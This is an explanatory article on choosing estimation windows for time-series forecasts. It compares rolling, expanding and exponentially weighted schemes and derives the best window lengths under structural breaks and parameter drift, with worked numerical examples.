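# Rolling-window re-estimation in time-series forecasting: how much past data to use and how often to refit

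## Rolling, expanding and fixed estimation windows

A time series is a sequence of measurements ordered in time, such as hourly electricity prices, monthly inflation or a shop's daily sales. To forecast one, a statistician usually chooses a model, which is a rule with unknown numbers (parameters), and estimates the parameters from past observations. Most forecasters issue a new forecast every day or month, and new observations arrive in between, so they have to decide how much past data to use and how often to re-estimate the model. In rolling-window re-estimation, a common practice, the forecaster fits the model only to the most recent stretch of data and moves that stretch forward as time passes.

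In *Rolling Window Selection for Out-of-Sample Forecasting with Time-Varying Parameters*, Inoue, Jin and Rossi (2014) ask whether someone forecasting inflation in 2018 should use the last 30 years of data or the last 10. They observe that forecasters mostly choose the window arbitrarily or from past experience. Their examples include a ten-year window of monthly data for exchange rates, which contains 120 observations, and a ten-year window of quarterly data for inflation, which contains 40.

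The estimation window is the span of past observations used to estimate a model's parameters. It is called the calibration window in energy papers and the training window in machine-learning papers.

### The schemes on one timeline

For example, an electricity trader with 1,000 days of data might forecast the next day's price every day as a constant plus a coefficient times the demand expected for that day. The estimation window is 364 days, or exactly 52 weeks, so it includes each day of the week equally often. The trader re-estimates the constant and the coefficient every seven days, which is the refitting interval.

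The first forecast can be made at the end of day 364. This is the first forecast origin, a point at which a forecaster issues a forecast using only the data available by then. The timeline has 636 forecast origins, one each day from day 364 to day 999, and 91 estimations, one every seven days from day 364 to day 994.

With a rolling window, the trader keeps the length at 364 days and drops the oldest week whenever a new week comes in. With an expanding window, which economists often call recursive, the trader adds each new week and drops nothing. With a fixed window, the trader estimates once, on days 1 to 364, and keeps those parameters for all 636 forecasts. West and McCracken (1995) give the standard definitions in *Regression-Based Tests of Predictive Ability*. If t is the forecast origin and R the length of the initial window, the rolling scheme uses observations t−R+1 to t, the recursive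 scheme uses 1 to t, and the fixed scheme always uses 1 to R.

| Scheme | Days behind the parameters on day 371 | Days behind the parameters on day 994 | Average age of those data on day 994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling | 8–371 | 631–994 | 181.5 days |
| Expanding | 1–371 | 1–994 | 496.5 days |
| Estimated once | 1–364 | 1–364 | 811.5 days |

Even a new rolling estimate roughly reflects conditions half a window ago, because that is the average age of its data. Refitting weekly rather than daily adds at most six days to that age.

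Papers use these names inconsistently. *Sharpe Ratio Inference after Machine Learning* (2026) uses "fixed window" for the scheme with a single estimation and calls the rolling scheme a "moving window". Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, uses "fixed window" for a rolling window of fixed length. Zanotti also treats the single estimation as a very long refitting interval. If the trader's refitting interval were longer than the 636 days of forecasts, the model would be estimated only once, and a rolling and an expanding window would give identical results. Zanotti adds that most practitioners choose the expanding window, especially when their series are short.

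A rolling window drops old observations abruptly. If the price spikes on day 200, the spike counts in full at the refit on day 560 and not at all at the refit on day 567, so the estimates can jump even if nothing happened in the market that week. *Exponentially Weighted Moving Models* (Luxenberg and Boyd, 2024) describes the rolling window as a set of weights, with a weight of 1 for each of the last R observations and 0 for everything older. A smooth alternative is to reduce the weight gradually with age, so that an observation k days old gets the weight δ^k, where the forgetting factor δ is a little below 1.

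Forecasters usually state δ as a half-life, the age at which the weight has halved, which equals −log 2 / log δ. The effective window is about 1/(1−δ), according to the lecture notes *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026). For an effective window of 364 days, the trader would need δ ≈ 0.9973, a half-life of about 252 days. Half-lives in finance are often much shorter. *A Simple Method for Predicting Covariance Matrices of Financial Returns* (2023) cites the factor of 0.94 suggested in RiskMetrics, a standard method for measuring market risk. That factor has a half-life of around 11 days.

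The "effective" length is only a rough equivalence, since a day 364 days old still carries 37% of the newest day's weight. Exponential weighting is easy to compute for an average, or for a regression that minimises squared errors, because the forecaster can update a few running sums and throw the old data away. For most other models, as Luxenberg and Boyd explain, an exact calculation needs the whole history, and the problem grows with every period. The forecaster also still has to choose δ, just as they would have to choose a window length, and in the ordinary version the same δ applies to every coefficient.

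### Four things that "updating" can mean

On day 370 the trader issues a forecast with parameters from day 364, but with the latest figure for expected demand. Putting new inputs into an unchanged rule is the kind of updating that takes the least computation. It happens even under the fixed scheme, since later data still enter the predictions, as West and McCracken note. A model with old parameters may therefore be less out of date than it sounds. If the rule predicts tomorrow's price from today's price, a jump in the price level affects the next forecast without re-estimation.

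*Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) takes the terms "updating" and "recalibration" from Tashman's *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy* (2000). Updating gives the model new inputs without changing its parameters. Recalibration changes the parameters, either by re-estimating them from scratch or by making small adjustments as data come in. Statisticians who use classical methods such as exponential smoothing normally refit at every forecast origin, while users of machine-learning models mostly pass in new inputs and retrain from time to time.

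Many models also have settings that ordinary estimation does not determine, such as the strength of a penalty on large coefficients. A forecaster tunes these by trying several values and comparing the errors on a validation sample, a stretch of data held back from estimation. In *Empirical Asset Pricing via Ensemble Gaussian Process Regression* (2022), the validation sample moves forward together with the training data. Zanotti re-estimates the models in full at each refit but does not re-tune their settings, because a new search would take a lot of computation and would probably change little. The length of the estimation window is also a setting, so a trader could reconsider the 364 days as well as the coefficients.

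The most far-reaching update is a new model form. The trader might add a forecast of wind power to the rule, or replace the straight line with a curve. *On the update frequency of univariate forecasting models* (Spiliotis and Petropoulos, 2024) separates this step from parameter estimation and compares schedules ranging from a complete respecification at every review to no updating at all. Intermediate schedules could match or beat the full one with much less computation. To interpret a finding that "updating" did or did not help, readers need to know which of these operations the study varied.

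### Stable series and stable relations

*ARIMA models*, a chapter of OTexts' online forecasting textbook, defines a series as stationary if its statistical properties do not depend on when it is observed. Hewamalage and colleagues give the strict definition, in which the joint distribution of any run of consecutive values stays the same when the run shifts in time. A series with a trend or seasonality is not stationary. The choice between a short and a long window depends on whether the relation being estimated is stable over time, not on whether the series is stationary.

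A random walk is non-stationary, but the rule that generates it never changes. Each value equals the previous value plus an unpredictable step that averages zero, so the series wanders without limit and the best forecast is always the latest value. The coefficient that links tomorrow's value to today's equals one on every day of the sample, so old data are no more misleading than new data for estimating it.

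If the same forecaster instead predicts the random walk with the average of the window, the parameter is the level of the series, which changes every day. The best window is then a single observation, which gives the latest-value forecast again. Whether a relation is stable therefore depends on the model as well as the series.

In the opposite case, the series looks stable but its relation to the predictor changes. Suppose a daily price, measured as a deviation from normal, equals 0.5 times some predictor plus noise through day 500, and the coefficient changes to −0.5 from day 501. The predictor is distributed symmetrically around zero and is independent from day to day. The price then has exactly the same distribution before and after the change, so a chart of the price alone would not reveal it. But the old rule now gives forecasts with the wrong sign. On the trader's timeline, the estimated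 coefficients would be as follows, apart from noise.

| Refit on day | True value | Rolling, 364 days | Expanding | Exponential, δ ≈ 0.9973 | Estimated once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 497 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 602 | −0.50 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 749 | −0.50 | −0.18 | 0.17 | −0.07 | 0.50 |
| 868 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.08 | −0.20 | 0.50 |
| 994 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.00 | −0.29 | 0.50 |

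The single estimate stays the same at every date. The rolling window takes a full year to drop all data from the old regime, and its coefficient has the wrong sign for the first half of that year. The expanding window ends with a coefficient of about zero, which makes the predictor look useless even though it was informative every day. Exponential weights react slightly sooner than the rolling window but still give some weight to data from the old regime at the end.

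A change like the one after day 500 is a structural break, an abrupt and lasting change in the relation that the model estimates. Hewamalage and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any sudden change in a series, such as a shift in its level, and note the overlap with what machine-learning researchers call sudden concept drift. A shift in the price level need not be a break in the narrower sense. If expected demand rises permanently but its relation to the price stays the same, the trader's rule still works.

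Gradual change in the relation is called parameter drift. A rolling window suits drift more naturally than breaks, because it discards old data at a steady pace without requiring anyone to date a change. *Reservoir Computing for Macroeconomic Forecasting with Mixed Frequency Data* (2022) draws this distinction, noting that a proper treatment of breaks would require the forecaster to identify when they occurred.

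### Measuring forecast errors

To compare windows, a forecaster scores the forecast errors each one produces. A forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast. Suppose the trader's errors on four days are 2, −2, 2 and −6 euros. The mean absolute error (MAE) ignores the signs and averages the sizes, which gives 3 euros. The mean squared forecast error (MSFE) averages the squares, which gives (4 + 4 + 4 + 36)/4 = 12 squared euros. Its square root, the root mean squared error (RMSE), is about 3.5 euros.

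After squaring, the one bad day accounts for three quarters of the total, so a few price spikes can determine a ranking by MSFE but barely affect one by MAE. The best forecast also depends on the measure. Hewamalage and colleagues explain that the mean of the possible outcomes minimises squared error and the median minimises absolute error, and the two differ when the distribution is lopsided.

Theorists mostly work with the MSFE because it splits into noise that no model could predict and excess error, which comes from wrong parameter estimates. In the example above, with a predictor of variance one, the excess error is the squared gap between the estimated and the true coefficient. By day 994 it is 1 for the trader who estimated once, 0.25 with the expanding window and 0.04 with exponential weights. With the rolling window, only the sampling noise in the estimate remains.

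Such scores normally come from a backtest, which replays history and makes each forecast using only the data available at its forecast origin. The trader's backtest produces 636 errors to average. A backtest with an advancing origin is usually called "rolling-origin evaluation". This name can cause another confusion, because the origin also rolls forward under an expanding window.

The hard part is keeping later information out. Hewamalage and colleagues describe some easy ways to fail, such as rescaling the entire series before dividing it into past and future, or building a one-day-ahead model on whole-day statistics when the forecast's users go home at five, before the day's data are complete. Choosing the window length has the same problem. A trader who picks 364 days because that length had the lowest error over the whole replay has used the outcome to choose the method.

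### Noise against outdatedness

A short window gives noisy estimates, because chance events in a small sample move the coefficients around. The variance of an estimate is roughly proportional to one over the window length, so a window a quarter as long doubles the typical estimation error. Relations also change in practice, so a long window can give outdated estimates. If they never changed, more data would always give better estimates, and the expanding window would be the natural choice. Inoue and colleagues describe the choice of window as a balance between these two sources of excess error. Djogbenou (2026), in *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities*, finds the same trade-off in a harder setting, where the predictors are themselves estimates that summarise a large number of economic series.

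A simulation in *Quantitative Methods in Finance* generates 500 quarters of data in which the effect of economic slack on inflation falls smoothly from 0.45 to 0.15, then estimates that effect with rolling windows of different lengths. Estimates from 40-quarter windows are erratic, while those from 160-quarter windows are smooth but lag well behind the decline. An 80-quarter window gives the smallest error, and the error rises with shorter or longer windows.

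On real data, the U-shaped relationship between window length and forecast error can be shallow or missing. *Forecasting under Long Memory and Nonstationarity* (2019) tests rolling windows of 60 to 360 months on monthly inflation and finds that medium windows of 120 to 240 months work well. It also tests windows of 125 to 1,000 observations on realized volatility, a measure of how strongly a market price has fluctuated. There, the error hardly changes beyond 250 observations, and an expanding window gives almost identical results.

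## The best window after an abrupt change: what theory shows

When a forecaster knows when a relation changed, the obvious response is to estimate only on the data since then. In May 2023 the chair of a parliamentary committee asked Huw Pill, the Bank of England's chief economist, why a bank more than 300 years old looked only at the last 30 years to judge the risks to inflation. Pesaran and Smith (2024) recount in *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* that Pill pointed to the policy regime, since the Bank had targeted inflation in those 30 years but not in the earlier period of high inflation. They add that the three decades to 2019 were also free of large shocks such as the pandemic.

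Dropping all the old data also makes the estimates noisier, so the best window often includes some observations from before the break.

### A mean that jumps once

Suppose a series equals its mean plus independent noise with variance s², and the mean is constant except for a jump of d at a known date. The forecaster predicts the next value by averaging the observations in the estimation window. The window contains v1 observations from before the jump and v2 from after it, so its length is v = v1 + v2.

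This average misses the new mean for two reasons. The noise in v observations gives it a variance of s²/v. The old observations also come from a mean that was d away, so they shift the average by d times their share of the window. The excess error is therefore:

excess error = s²/v + d²(v1/v)²

Adding old observations lowers the first term and raises the second. To find the best mix, write p for the old share v1/v. Since v2 is given, v equals v2/(1−p), and the excess error becomes s²(1−p)/v2 + d²p². Its derivative with respect to p is zero at:

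best old share = s²/(2d²v2)

If this comes to one or more, the forecaster should use all the data.

For example, suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1, with 180 observations before the jump and 20 after it.

| Size of jump, d | Best old share | Excess error, post-break data only | Excess error, best window | Excess error, all 200 observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | all the data | 0.050 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
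| 0.25 | 40% | 0.050 | 0.040 | 0.056 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 0.0475 | 0.2075 |
| 1 | 2.5% | 0.050 | 0.049 | 0.815 |

For the jump of 0.5, a share of 10% means about two old observations. For the jump of 0.25, 40% means about 13.

Putting the best share p back into the formula gives an excess error of (s²/v2)(1 − p/2). The best window therefore reduces excess error by a fraction p/2 compared with using post-break data alone, which is 5% for the jump of 0.5 and 20% for the jump of 0.25. The reduction is less than half whenever the formula gives a share below one. It can be larger for very small jumps, where using all the data is best, and is 74% in the first row.

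These reductions are small compared with the unpredictable noise. For the jump of 0.5, the total MSFE falls from 1.05 with post-break data alone to 1.0475, or by about 0.2%. Ignoring the jump and using all 200 observations raises it to 1.2075, 15% above the post-break figure. A forecaster who is sure of a sizeable jump therefore loses little by discarding everything before it.

The formula also shows that old data help most when the jump is too small to detect. The standard error of the post-break average is s/√v2, or 0.22 in the example. A statistical test starts to detect a jump at roughly two standard errors, and at that size the best share of old data is one eighth and the saving is about 6%. If the jump is smaller than one standard error, any amount of old data is better than none.

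The best window length also changes as new data arrive. For the jump of 0.25, the forecaster should use all the data until there are eight observations from after the jump. The best window has 50 observations when 10 have arrived since the jump, 33 when 20 have arrived, and 109 when 100 have arrived. A rolling window of fixed length can't shrink and then grow in this way. An expanding window is right at the start, but it keeps the old data long after they have stopped being useful.

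### From a mean to a regression

The same trade-off appears in regression. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, study a model whose coefficients, noise variance or both change once. They write the MSFE as the post-break noise variance times 1 + B + E, where B is the squared bias from old data and E is the variance from estimating the coefficients. With a single predictor, each older observation in the window raises B. It also lowers E if the noise was no larger before the break than after it.

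The best window includes a larger share of pre-break data when the coefficients changed little, the noise variance rose at the break, or few observations have arrived since. The first and last of these effects follow from the formula for the mean. Pesaran and Timmermann find similar results when they average over the possible values of a single predictor, and in their calculation the best window also reaches further back when the predictor varies little relative to the noise.

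If the noise variance and the behavior of the predictors stay the same across the break, their formula for the best share replaces the jump d in the formula for the mean with the shift that the changed coefficients cause in the particular forecast being made. If one coefficient rose and another fell, the two changes may cancel at today's values of the predictors, and old data then do little harm.

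The other difference is that the share is multiplied by a factor that averages roughly the number of coefficients. With five coefficients, 20 post-break observations and a shift of half a noise standard deviation, the best old share would be around 50%, compared with 10% for a simple mean. Twenty observations give a fairly good estimate of one mean but poor estimates of five coefficients, so a larger model gains more from old data.

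A change in the noise variance matters because less noisy observations are more informative. For the simple mean, with a jump of 0.5 and a post-break noise variance of 1, the best old share rises from 10% to 14% if the variance before the break was 0.5. It falls to 6% if the earlier variance was 1.5, and to zero if it was 2 or more.

If only the noise changed and it increased, the forecaster should use all the data for the estimates. Pesaran and Timmermann point out that the margin of error should still be based on the new, higher variance. If the noise decreased, the answer can depend on how much old data there is. Suppose the variance fell from 4 to 1 and the mean did not change. Adding 20 old observations to 20 new ones raises the excess error from 0.050 to 0.0625, but adding 180 lowers it to 0.0185. A few old observations increase the error because they are noisier but get the same weight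 as the new ones, but with enough of them the noise averages out.

#### When the predictors are past values of the series

The regression results assume strictly exogenous predictors, which are independent of past, present and future noise. Temperature may come close to meeting this assumption when used to forecast electricity prices, but yesterday's price does not, because a shock that raises today's price also raises the predictor for tomorrow.

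In such an autoregressive model, short samples bias the estimated coefficients even without a break. The estimate of persistence, or how strongly one value carries over to the next, is usually too low. Pesaran and Timmermann (2003), in *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks*, show that after a break, old data can reduce this bias as well as the variance. If persistence fell at the break, the old observations raise the estimate and offset the bias, but if persistence rose, they lower the estimate further. The value of old data therefore depends on the direction of the break, whereas the formula for the mean uses only its size.

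The forecast error may also have more than one low point as the window lengthens. Nocciola (2019), in *Finite sample forecast properties and window length under breaks in cointegrated systems*, simulates two series that wander but stay tied to each other by a long-run relation. In one experiment, the relation weakens and its constant rises. With only 10 observations after the break, adding pre-break data at first raises the error, which peaks at five old observations. With 20 or more old observations, the error is lower than with none, and the longest window tested is the best. Someone who lengthened the window step by step and stopped when the error first rose would therefore miss the best choice. With 100 observations after the break, the best window includes just three old ones.

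### Weighting observations instead of cutting them off

Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2013), in *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, derive the weights that minimise the MSFE when each observation can take any weight, rather than only the one or zero that a window assigns. If the mean jumps once, all observations from the same regime get the same weight. Each observation after the jump gets 1 + v1·d²/s² times the weight of one before it, where v1 is the number of observations available from before the jump.

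With 180 old observations, 20 new ones and a jump of 0.5, each new observation gets 46 times the weight of an old one. The old data together get about 16% of the weight, and the excess error is 0.042, compared with 0.0475 for the best window. With a jump of 0.25, each new observation gets about 12 times the weight of an old one, the old data together get 42%, and the excess error is 0.029, compared with 0.040 for the best window.

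The optimal weights improve on the best window by spreading the weight on the old regime over more observations. For the smaller jump, the best window puts 40% of its weight on about 13 old observations, few enough that their noise matters. The optimal weights spread a similar total over all 180 old observations, so most of the noise averages out. The bias is about the same in both cases.

Anatolyev and Kitov (2007), in *Using all observations when forecasting under structural breaks*, had already proposed weights that change only at the breaks. In their simulations, these weights also gave lower forecast errors than a window did.

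Exponential weights decline too smoothly to match a single jump, but they can still beat the best window when the jump is small. In the same example, a forgetting factor of 0.95 gives an excess error of 0.034 for the jump of 0.25, which is lower than the best window gives. For a jump of 1, it gives 0.154, about three times the error from using post-break data alone.

With more than one break, the newest data should not always get the highest weight. Pesaran and colleagues give an example with 100 observations and breaks after the 30th and the 60th. If the example is applied to a mean, the level was half a noise standard deviation below today's in the oldest regime and one and a half above it in the middle one. The best weights are then about 1.4% for each observation in the oldest regime, 0.5% in the middle and 1.1% in the newest. The oldest data are biased downwards and the middle data upwards,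 so these weights cancel almost all of the bias. The excess error is 0.011, less than half of the 0.025 from using the last 40 observations alone. No single window ending today could match this, because to reach the oldest regime it would have to include the middle one at full weight.

These weights require the size and date of each break, which forecasters rarely know. Pesaran and colleagues find that in large samples an error in the date matters more than an error in the size. The derivation of the weights also excludes models that use past values of the series.

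To avoid depending on either, they average the optimal weights over all possible break dates, treating each as equally likely. In large samples, the resulting weight on observation t of T is roughly proportional to −log(1 − t/T), except that the last observation gets the same weight as the one before it. With 100 observations, the newest gets about 4.5% of the weight, the 90th 2.3%, the 50th 0.7% and the 10th 0.1%.

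In the running example, this scheme would give an excess error of about 0.038 for the jump of 0.25, slightly better than the best window, without using any information about the break. For the jump of 0.5, the excess error would be about 0.12, which is lower than from ignoring the break but more than twice the error from using only the 20 post-break observations. Knowing the break date therefore reduces the error substantially when the jump is large, which is also when the date is easiest to estimate. Pesaran and Timmermann likewise propose rules for choosing or combining windows when the break is uncertain.

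### Forecasting immediately after a break

All these results assume that the break has already happened and that no other break occurs before the outcome. If the mean jumps after the forecast origin, every window contains only data from the old regime, and the forecast misses by about d whatever the window's length. In February 2022, when the latest inflation figure was 5.4%, the Bank of England forecast 5.5% for the first quarter of 2023. The outcome was 10.2%, as Pesaran and Smith report. Russia invaded Ukraine later in February 2022, and no choice of past data could have reflected the effects.

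In the first periods after a break, the forecaster has very little relevant data. Hännikäinen (2016), in *Selection of an estimation window in the presence of data revisions*, explains that a post-break window is not feasible at this stage because tests detect breaks only after a long lag, and even a forecaster who knew the break date would need at least two or three observations for each parameter. A further difficulty with economic data is that statistical offices revise the newest figures, so a break may not be apparent in the first release.

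Hännikäinen uses US output growth and inflation to compare windows and weighting schemes that require no information about the break. The expanding window often gives the most accurate forecasts. For inflation after the break of the early 1980s, the alternatives' errors are 7.5% to 52.9% larger than the expanding window's. The differences are smaller for output growth from late 2008 to early 2011.

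This agrees with the formula for the mean, under which using all the data is best while v2 is below s²/(2d²). But that period lasts only two observations for a jump of 0.5 standard deviations, and it does not occur for a jump of one standard deviation or more. Just after a large jump, the long average is badly biased and the post-break average is very noisy. With a single new observation, the post-break average has an excess error of s², so its MSFE is twice the unavoidable noise.

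#### Devices that adapt to a new level

Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, focus on the forecasting model rather than the window. They argue that the most damaging breaks are location shifts, which are changes in the level around which a series or relation settles. A change in how strongly a series responds to its own past may cause no systematic error if the series averages zero, but it can make individual errors larger.

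Many economic forecasting models are vulnerable to location shifts because they include equilibrium correction, which means they predict that variables will move back towards their usual relation to one another. If the usual level of that relation has changed, the models keep predicting a return to the old level.

Suppose a single series closes half of the gap to its normal level each period, and that level suddenly changes from 0 to 10. Without noise, the series rises from 0 to 5, then 7.5, then 8.75. A model fitted before the change still predicts that the series will lose half of its distance from 0 each period, so its forecasts are always 5 too low.

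Clements and Hendry describe two devices that recover faster. The double-differenced device forecasts that the next change will equal the latest one. The differenced equilibrium-correction model also starts from the latest change, but adjusts it for that change's effect on the gap. In the example, it predicts the next change will be half the latest one.

| Period after the shift | Actual change | Error, old model | Error, double-differenced device | Error, differenced model |
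|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 5 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 5 | −1.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 5 | −0.625 | 0 |

All three have the same error in the first period, because nobody had seen the shift when the forecast was made. Afterwards the devices succeed because the latest change already reflects the new level. It also reflects any other influence that the model leaves out, so the forecaster does not need to know what changed or why. The old model in this comparison keeps its original parameters. Re-estimating it would gradually move its estimates to the new level, but with a long window this could take many periods.

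The devices make forecasts noisier because they carry forward the latest random shock, which is part of the latest change but will not recur. Without a shift, the error variance of the differenced model is twice that of the original model. In the example, the double-differenced device does worse still, with more than three times the variance. After a shift, the differenced model is better if the old model's persistent miss exceeds one noise standard deviation. Here the miss is 5, so differencing helps if the noise has a standard deviation of less than 5.

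Such a device estimates the current level from the latest observation or two, but can estimate the other coefficients from a much longer window. Martinez, Castle and Hendry (2022), in *Smooth robust multi-horizon forecasts*, similarly describe naive predictors as local estimates of a long-run relation that adapt quickly but add variance. They average several of these estimates to reduce the noise, which helps most at longer horizons. In their applications to UK productivity and ten-year US Treasury yields, their approach greatly reduces the persistent errors of macroeconomic models and professional forecasters.

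Smoothing brings back the original trade-off on a smaller scale. Another remedy is to use information from outside the series. Castle, Clements and Hendry distinguish robust devices from forecasting during a break, when the forecaster has partial information about the changes under way. For example, a forecaster could learn from an announced tax change that a price level is about to shift, before any estimation window contains an observation from the new regime.

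## The best window when the relation drifts: what theory shows

Many relations drift instead of changing on a single date. For example, the effect of demand on the electricity price may shift slightly every month as new wind farms open. Data then become less reliable gradually as they age, with no clear cutoff. The best window length depends on how fast the relation drifts relative to the noise in each observation.

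### A mean that takes random steps

Suppose, as before, that a series equals its mean plus independent noise with variance s², and that the forecaster averages the last R observations. The mean now follows a random walk whose steps have variance q.

As before, the noise adds s²/R to the excess error. The drift adds to it because older observations do not reflect the latest steps. A step that the mean took k periods ago is missing from R − k of the R observations, so the average misses that share of it. These shares run evenly from almost one for the newest step down to zero for the oldest, and the average of their squares is about one third. Since the steps are independent, R of them add about qR/3 in total:

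excess error ≈ s²/R + qR/3

The formula leaves out a constant of about q/2, which is the same for every window length. The sum is smallest where the two terms are equal:

best R = √(3s²/q)

For example, if the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and q is 0.0004, a typical step is 2% of that standard deviation. The best window is then 87 days, with an excess error of 0.023. Over that window, the level typically moves by less than a fifth of the noise standard deviation, which would be hard to see in a chart. For a daily price whose noise has a standard deviation of 10 euros, these values mean that the normal level moves by about 20 cents a day.

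If the drift is ten times as fast, with typical steps of 20% of the noise, q is 0.04. The best window shrinks to about nine observations and the excess error rises to 0.23. The table shows how much error a wrong window adds in both cases.

| Window length | Rise in excess error | Rise in total MSFE, q = 0.0004 | Rise in total MSFE, q = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times too long or too short | 8% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
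| 2 times too long or too short | 25% | 0.6% | 5% |
| 4 times too long or too short | 113% | 2.5% | 21% |

When drift is slow, a window half or twice the best length gives forecasts almost as accurate as the best window does. This is useful because q is difficult to estimate. The square root in the formula also reduces the effect of errors in q, so overestimating q by a factor of four only halves the chosen window.

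Larger errors in window length do matter. In the slow-drift example, the electricity trader's 364-day window from the first section would be about four times too long and would raise the MSFE by 2.8%. An expanding window would raise it by 11% once it held 1,000 days, and the loss would keep growing. A 364-day window would be the right length if the typical daily step were only about 0.5% of the noise.

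Giraitis, Kapetanios and Price (2013), in *Adaptive forecasting in the presence of recent and ongoing structural change*, derive the same two terms as part of a general theory of weighted averages. They also show that the average of the last two observations has a lower error than the latest one alone when the noise variance exceeds half the step variance.

In a regression, the best window also depends on how many coefficients drift. Suppose the predictors are unrelated and equally variable. If five coefficients all drift at the same speed, both terms of the formula grow fivefold and the best window stays at 87. If only one of the five drifts, only the noise term grows fivefold, and the best window lengthens to about 194. A single window is then a compromise, too long for the drifting coefficient and too short for the others. Inoue and colleagues warn that this problem gets worse in models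 with many predictors.

### Exponential weights instead of a cut-off

Under this kind of drift, an observation gradually becomes less useful as it ages, but the 87-day rolling window gives equal weight to every observation from the last 87 days and no weight to older ones.

Exponential weights avoid both problems. With an effective window of N = 1/(1−δ), their excess error is about s²/(2N) + qN/2. This is smallest at N = s/√q, where it equals s√q. In the slow-drift example, the best N is 50 days, which gives a δ of 0.98 and an excess error of 0.020.

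Compared with the 87-day window, these weights emphasize the last 27 days more and days 28 to 87 less. About 18% of the total weight goes to older data, which the window drops. The weights reduce both the error from noise and the error from drift from about 0.0115 to 0.010 each.

The best rolling window therefore has about 15% more excess error than the best exponential weights. As a share of the total MSFE, the difference is only 0.3% with slow drift and 2.5% with q = 0.04, rising to about 5% when the steps are as large as the noise. *Some properties of a simple moving average when applied to forecasting* (1999) likewise reports that the difference is typically less than 3%, and suggests that this may be why empirical comparisons of the two methods were inconclusive.

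In *Old dog, new tricks*, Svetunkov and Petropoulos (2017) tested the rolling average on 664 series of monthly pharmaceutical sales, each 25 months long, and found it more accurate than exponential smoothing and other simple methods.

No other weights would improve much on exponential ones. Pesaran and colleagues find that when the mean follows a random walk and the history is long, the best weights of any shape are approximately exponential, with a forgetting factor δ that satisfies (1−δ)²/δ = q/s². The approximation can be poor when the history is short and δ is close to one. The gradual decline matters more than the exact shape. In the same example, weights that fall linearly to zero over 129 days would give an excess error of 0.0207, compared with 0.020 for exponential weights.

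However, exponential weighting is just as sensitive to a wrong setting. Here too, halving or doubling the best N raises the excess error by a quarter. If N is off by a factor of more than about 1.7, a well-chosen rolling window would have done better.

The best effective window for exponential weights, N, is also only about 58% as long as the best rolling window, R. If the trader's best rolling window were 364 days, the best exponential weights would have an effective window of 210 days and a half-life of about 146 days. Setting the effective window to 364 days, as in the rough conversion in the first section, would keep too much old data.

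#### When persistent noise looks like drift

All of this assumes that the noise is independent from one period to the next. Giraitis and colleagues simulate series of 200 observations and forecast the second half of each, comparing every method with the average of all past data. In one design, the noise is independent and the mean follows a random walk with steps a sixth as large as the noise. A 20-observation window lowers the MSFE by 38% and exponential weights with δ = 0.9 lower it by 41%, a small difference that is consistent with the formulas.

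In another design the mean never changes, but 70% of each period's noise carries over to the next. The 20-observation window is 3% worse than the full average, while exponential weights with δ = 0.7 are 39% better because they follow the latest noise, which has not yet faded. Using the last value alone does almost as well, and a model that estimates the persistence is 44% better than the full average.

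Very short windows may work best because the model lacks a term for yesterday's value, even if the relation is not drifting fast. With that term included, the same data could support a much longer window.

### Smooth change and the two-thirds rule

A random walk keeps changing direction, but some relations move steadily one way for years, like the effect of economic slack on inflation in the simulation in the first section. Inoue and colleagues study this case for regressions in general, letting each coefficient be an unknown smooth function of time. They also allow past values of the series as predictors, which the regression theory for breaks mostly excluded.

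A rolling regression is a local average in time, so its estimates lag about half a window behind. If a mean moves by b each period, the average misses by about bR/2. The squared miss grows with the square of the window length:

excess error ≈ s²/R + b²R²/4

If the mean rises by b per observation and the noise has standard deviation s, the best window is the cube root of 2s²/b². For example, if s is 1 and the mean rises by 1 over 1,000 observations, b is 0.001, the best window is 126 observations and the excess error is 0.012.

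For a random walk that typically moves just as far over the same 1,000 observations, the best window is only 55 observations, and the excess error is three times as large as for the straight line. This is because a random walk moves further over short stretches. In the last 50 observations, the straight line covers 5% of its total movement, while the random walk typically covers 22%.

With a steady trend, a window that is too long does more harm than one that is too short by the same factor. Doubling the best length raises the excess error by 67%, while halving the length raises it by 42%.

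Inoue and colleagues express the result in terms of T, the number of observations in the full sample. They hold the total path of the coefficients fixed as T grows, so the change per observation is proportional to 1/T. The rolling estimate's squared bias then grows as (R/T)² and its variance falls as 1/R, where R is the window length. Minimising 1/R + R²/T² gives a best window proportional to T to the power 2/3.

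The theorem requires that the coefficients are still changing at the forecast origin. At a turning point, where their path is briefly flat, the lag causes less error and the window can be longer. By the same reasoning, the best window length then grows in proportion to the sample size raised to the power 4/5.

#### What T means

In the theory behind the two-thirds rule, a larger T means that the same path is observed at more points, not that more time has passed. If the relation keeps drifting at the same speed, the best window does not change as the years go by.

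| Type of drift | Best window, 1,000 observations | 8,000 observations, same total change | 8,000 observations, same change per observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady slope | 126 | 504 | 126 |
| Random walk | 55 | 155 | 55 |

The middle column corresponds to sampling the same period eight times as often, provided each new observation has its own independent noise. The best window then contains more observations but covers less of the period. For the steady slope, the window falls from 12.6% to 6.3% of the sample. The power of T also depends on the type of drift. For a random walk with a fixed total spread, Giraitis and colleagues find that the best window grows only with the square root of T.

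Financial volatility is a case where more frequent sampling happens in practice. Foster and Nelson (1996), in *Continuous Record Asymptotics for Rolling Sample Variance Estimators*, derive the best windows for estimating a variance that changes over time. Andreou and Ghysels (2000), in *Rolling-Sample Volatility Estimators*, summarise their error formula, which has the same form as the one for the random-walk mean. One term falls as the window lengthens, and another rises in proportion to the window length, with a factor of one third. For a broad class of models in which volatility moves without jumps, the best weights again decline exponentially.

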